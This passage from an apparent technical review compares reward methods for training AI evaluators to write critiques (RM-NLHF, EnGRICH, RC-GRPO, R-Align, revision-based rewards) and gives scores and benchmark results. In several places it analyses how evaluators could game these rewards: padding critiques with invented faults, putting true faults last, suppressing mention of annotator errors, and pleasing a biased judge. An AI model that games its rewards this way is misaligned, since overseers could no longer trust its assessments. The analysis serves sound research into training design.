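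The last two rows differ only in whether the extra faults are real, and every score is the same for both. F1 includes precision, so neither critique earns the RM-NLHF bonus. Both get full marks on recall, so rewarding recall encourages an evaluator to list everything it can think of. Both also get full marks under EnGRICH, because its verifier checks only the points on the checklist. An evaluator could therefore add invented faults without losing marks, as long as they contradict nothing on the list. Li and colleagues found that EnGRICH's critiques were about as long as those from other methods, so the evaluator doesn't seem to have learned to pad them, but length doesn't show how many of the extra points were true.

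RM-NLHF's rule for fatal errors makes the precision requirement especially strict. If the human critique names a fatal error, the reference contains only that argument. An evaluator that names the same error and two other decisive faults gets an F1 of 2 × 1 / (3 + 1) = 0.5 and just misses the bonus.

Annotators' mistakes cause a different problem for the checklist. Suppose it contains one true point and one false point that the helper learned from a mistaken critique. An evaluator scores 0.67 if it makes the true point and ignores the false one, but only 0.5 if it also correctly disputes the false one. EnGRICH would then teach the evaluator not to mention the annotator's mistake.

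### RC-GRPO and R-Align

RC-GRPO, the method in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, also rewards the order of the reasons. GPT-5 first splits the human feedback into separate points. The evaluator lists its own reasons from most to least important, and a program matches each human point to at most one of them. The reward is the *average precision*:

sum of the precision at each matching position / number of human points

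Precision at position 3, for example, is the share of the first three reasons that match. If the evaluator gives only A's two points, it scores (1/1 + 2/2) / 2 = 1. If it gives the danger of overnight cooling first and then A's two points, it scores (1/2 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.58. Extra reasons at the end of the list don't lower the score, so an evaluator that notices a serious fault the annotator overlooked scores higher if it mentions the fault last than if it mentions it first.

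Wang and colleagues multiply this reward by 1 if the verdict is right and by 0 if it is wrong, so a critique that matches nothing earns zero even with a right verdict. Rewarding only the reasons did not work, because the evaluator began to give verdicts that contradicted its own critiques.

Their study also tested 19 existing models. When limited to five reasons, even the best gave only about 40% of the reasons humans gave, which the team sees as a large gap to close. But there is no figure for how many a second human annotator would give. In NVIDIA's *RLBFF* data, two annotators probably shared between 10% and 32% of the qualities they mentioned. The measures differ, but a second annotator might do no better than 40%.

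R-Align gives a single yes-or-no judgement on the whole critique. A model extracts the decisive factors from a reference critique and checks whether the evaluator identified them. The evaluator scores 1 if it identified them and its verdict is right, and 0 otherwise. A valid but different critique therefore scores no higher than a wrong verdict, as in RC-GRPO.

Lai and colleagues acknowledge that strict matching could penalise valid alternative reasoning, but they consider this mainly a theoretical concern because strong models rarely depart from the reference. To them, this suggests that the right reasons are fairly objective. However, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references, and models from different companies tend to raise the same points, so the agreement could reflect shared habits. For two of the three datasets, Gemini generated the reasons from the preference label alone. On those two, GPT-5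 in its reasoning mode failed to match the references in 3% and 7% of its correct verdicts, compared with 12% on HelpSteer3, where the references drew on human reviews. The datasets contain different questions, but the gap is what we would expect if models agree with each other more than with people.

### How large the gains are

All four studies report that rewarding critiques works better than rewarding verdicts alone. RC-GRPO raised the average over two benchmarks from 76.8% to 82.9% for a model with 14 billion parameters, and from 80.3% to 84.6% for a larger model. R-Align barely changed the accuracy of evaluators' verdicts on some benchmarks, but chatbots trained against its evaluators did better. The chatbot trained against the 14-billion-parameter evaluator averaged 61.7 over eight tests, compared with 59.4 when the evaluator had been rewarded only for its verdicts.

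Lai and colleagues also found that the share of verdicts that were right and had matching reasons predicted the chatbot's results well (a correlation of 0.95 on HelpSteer3), while plain accuracy predicted them poorly (0.37). But the calculation appears to include only seven evaluators, and training had rewarded two of them for this kind of match.

Li and colleagues ran several methods side by side on two small models. The table gives average scores over seven benchmarks of verdict accuracy.

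| Training | Comparisons used | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitation of human critiques | 12,000 | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| Verdicts only, with GRPO | 60,000 | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| RC-GRPO | 12,000 | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| RM-NLHF | 60,000 | 66.2 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 60,000 | 69.2 | 70.3 |

In this comparison, RM-NLHF was no better than rewarding verdicts alone. It scored 0.3 points higher on one model and 0.2 lower on the other. RC-GRPO can use only comparisons that have human critiques, so it trained on a fifth of the data, but it still came close to the verdict-only result. Imitation made one model worse than it was before training.

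The team that reported these results has a rival method, and it trained smaller models on less data than the RM-NLHF team did. Still, two of the three earlier methods showed no clear advantage the first time someone else ran them under shared conditions, and EnGRICH has not yet had such a test.

In EnGRICH's ablations, removing the critique reward lowers the average by 2.3 points on Qwen3-4B and 2.2 on Gemma. The evaluator's reasons also match the human ones less often. On Gemma, the share of correct verdicts with a mismatched critique rises from 17% to 26%. Removing the second attempts after eight failures lowers the average by about one point on either model.

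The evaluator's scores drop most, by 3.0 and 3.6 points on the two models, when the helper stops learning after it has learned to write checklists from human critiques. The evaluator then scores 0.3 points above verdict-only training on one model and 0.8 below it on the other, so what the helper learned by copying annotators was not enough on its own. For most comparisons, the helper's further training depends on which checklists favour critiques with the right verdict, so part of EnGRICH's gain may come from better use of verdicts. The human critiques also contribute, because scores rose as Li and colleagues increased the number of critiques from zero to 12,000.

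The benchmarks measure only verdicts, and the direct measures of critique quality mostly compare critiques with human ones, which favors evaluators trained to resemble annotators. Training chatbots against the evaluators is a more independent test. In the RM-NLHF study, four AI judges preferred the chatbot trained with the critique reward in 52% of comparisons and the verdict-only one in 39%. When Li and colleagues repeated the chatbot training with other models, RM-NLHF's chatbot scored within 0.6 points of the verdict-only one on all three tests, while EnGRICH's was ahead by 2.2 to 3.3 points.

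### Rewarding critiques that improve the work

Another approach needs no reference critique. An editing model revises the answer according to the critique, and the critic is rewarded if the revised answer is better. The critic can therefore receive full reward for a valid point that no annotator mentioned. In *RL4F* (2023), Akyürek and colleagues trained a small critic this way to help a much larger model repair its outputs. In the rice example, a critique about the danger of overnight cooling would lead the editor to remove the worst advice in the answer, while a critique about neater formatting would not.

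The difficulty is judging the revised answer. If no program can test it, another evaluator would have to judge it, and the critic would learn to cater to that evaluator's biases. If that evaluator favors long answers, the critic gets more reward for asking for additional detail than for pointing out a mistake.

The reward also depends on the editor. A capable editor may correct faults that the critique never mentioned, and a weak one may fail to fix a fault that the critique described well. A critic can also supply the right answer instead of criticising. If the original answer is good, the critic should find nothing wrong, but then there is no improvement to reward.

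The RM-NLHF and EnGRICH teams used revision to test finished evaluators, not to reward them during training. Wang and colleagues told the editor to change only what the critique named, to limit the editor's own influence on the result. Revisions based on RM-NLHF's critiques solved 87.2% of a set of programming problems, while revisions based on critiques from an evaluator trained only on verdicts solved 82.3%. If the test used the standard 164 problems, the difference is eight problems. On mathematics, the figures were 68.4% and 67.0%.

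Much of the improvement over the original answers probably came from choosing good answers to revise. In both cases, the RM-NLHF evaluator first selected the two best candidates. When it picked the best of eight answers without any revision, the results were 86.0% and 67.6%, only about one point lower. In EnGRICH's revision test, its critiques led to larger improvements than those of the other methods, but here too each evaluator chose its own pair of answers to revise, so the test measures selection and critique together.

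Revision rewards also apply to the critique as a whole. If one useful point improves the answer and the editor ignores three false ones, the false points get the same reward as the useful one. A developer could revise the answer once for each point to find out which helped, but that would multiply the computation needed for training.

### Using several critiques of the same answer

All four reference-based methods could use several critiques of the same comparison, but the results would depend on how they combined them. Suppose three annotators each give two valid reasons, all different, and the evaluator's critique contains exactly the two reasons one of them gave. The critique would earn RM-NLHF's bonus a third of the time if the method picked one annotator's critique at random as the reference, and every time if it compared the evaluator's critique with each annotator's separately and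 kept the best match.

Putting all six reasons into one reference is the worst option for this critique. Its F1 would be 2 × 2 / (2 + 6) = 0.5, and it would never earn the bonus, although it is as good as any annotator's. A developer could instead calculate precision against the combined list, so that the evaluator isn't penalized for a point that any annotator raised, and recall against the closest single critique, so that it doesn't have to find everything that three people found. Someone would first have to check the combined list for mistakes, as with any pooled list.

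EnGRICH could build its checklists from several critiques with little change. In the same example, the combined checklist gives a score of 4/8 = 0.5, which is low but still earns partial credit because EnGRICH has no cut-off. RC-GRPO could rank the combined reasons by importance and reward the evaluator for putting the most important ones first. Its current test set for creative writing excludes disagreement. Three annotators labelled each of 350 examples, and the team kept only the 207 on which the annotators agreed.

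R-Align already uses several critiques. For HelpSteer3, Gemini 3 Pro acts as a senior reviewer and merges the annotators' reviews into one coherent reference. Merging may keep or drop a valid reason that only one annotator gave, depending on what the model treats as coherent. Neither Lai and colleagues' main experiments nor those of the other three studies compare merged references with single ones.

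Li and colleagues varied how many comparisons had a human critique, but not how many critiques each comparison had. A developer who can pay for 12,000 critiques could collect one for each of 12,000 comparisons or three for each of 4,000, and none of these experiments shows which would train the better evaluator.
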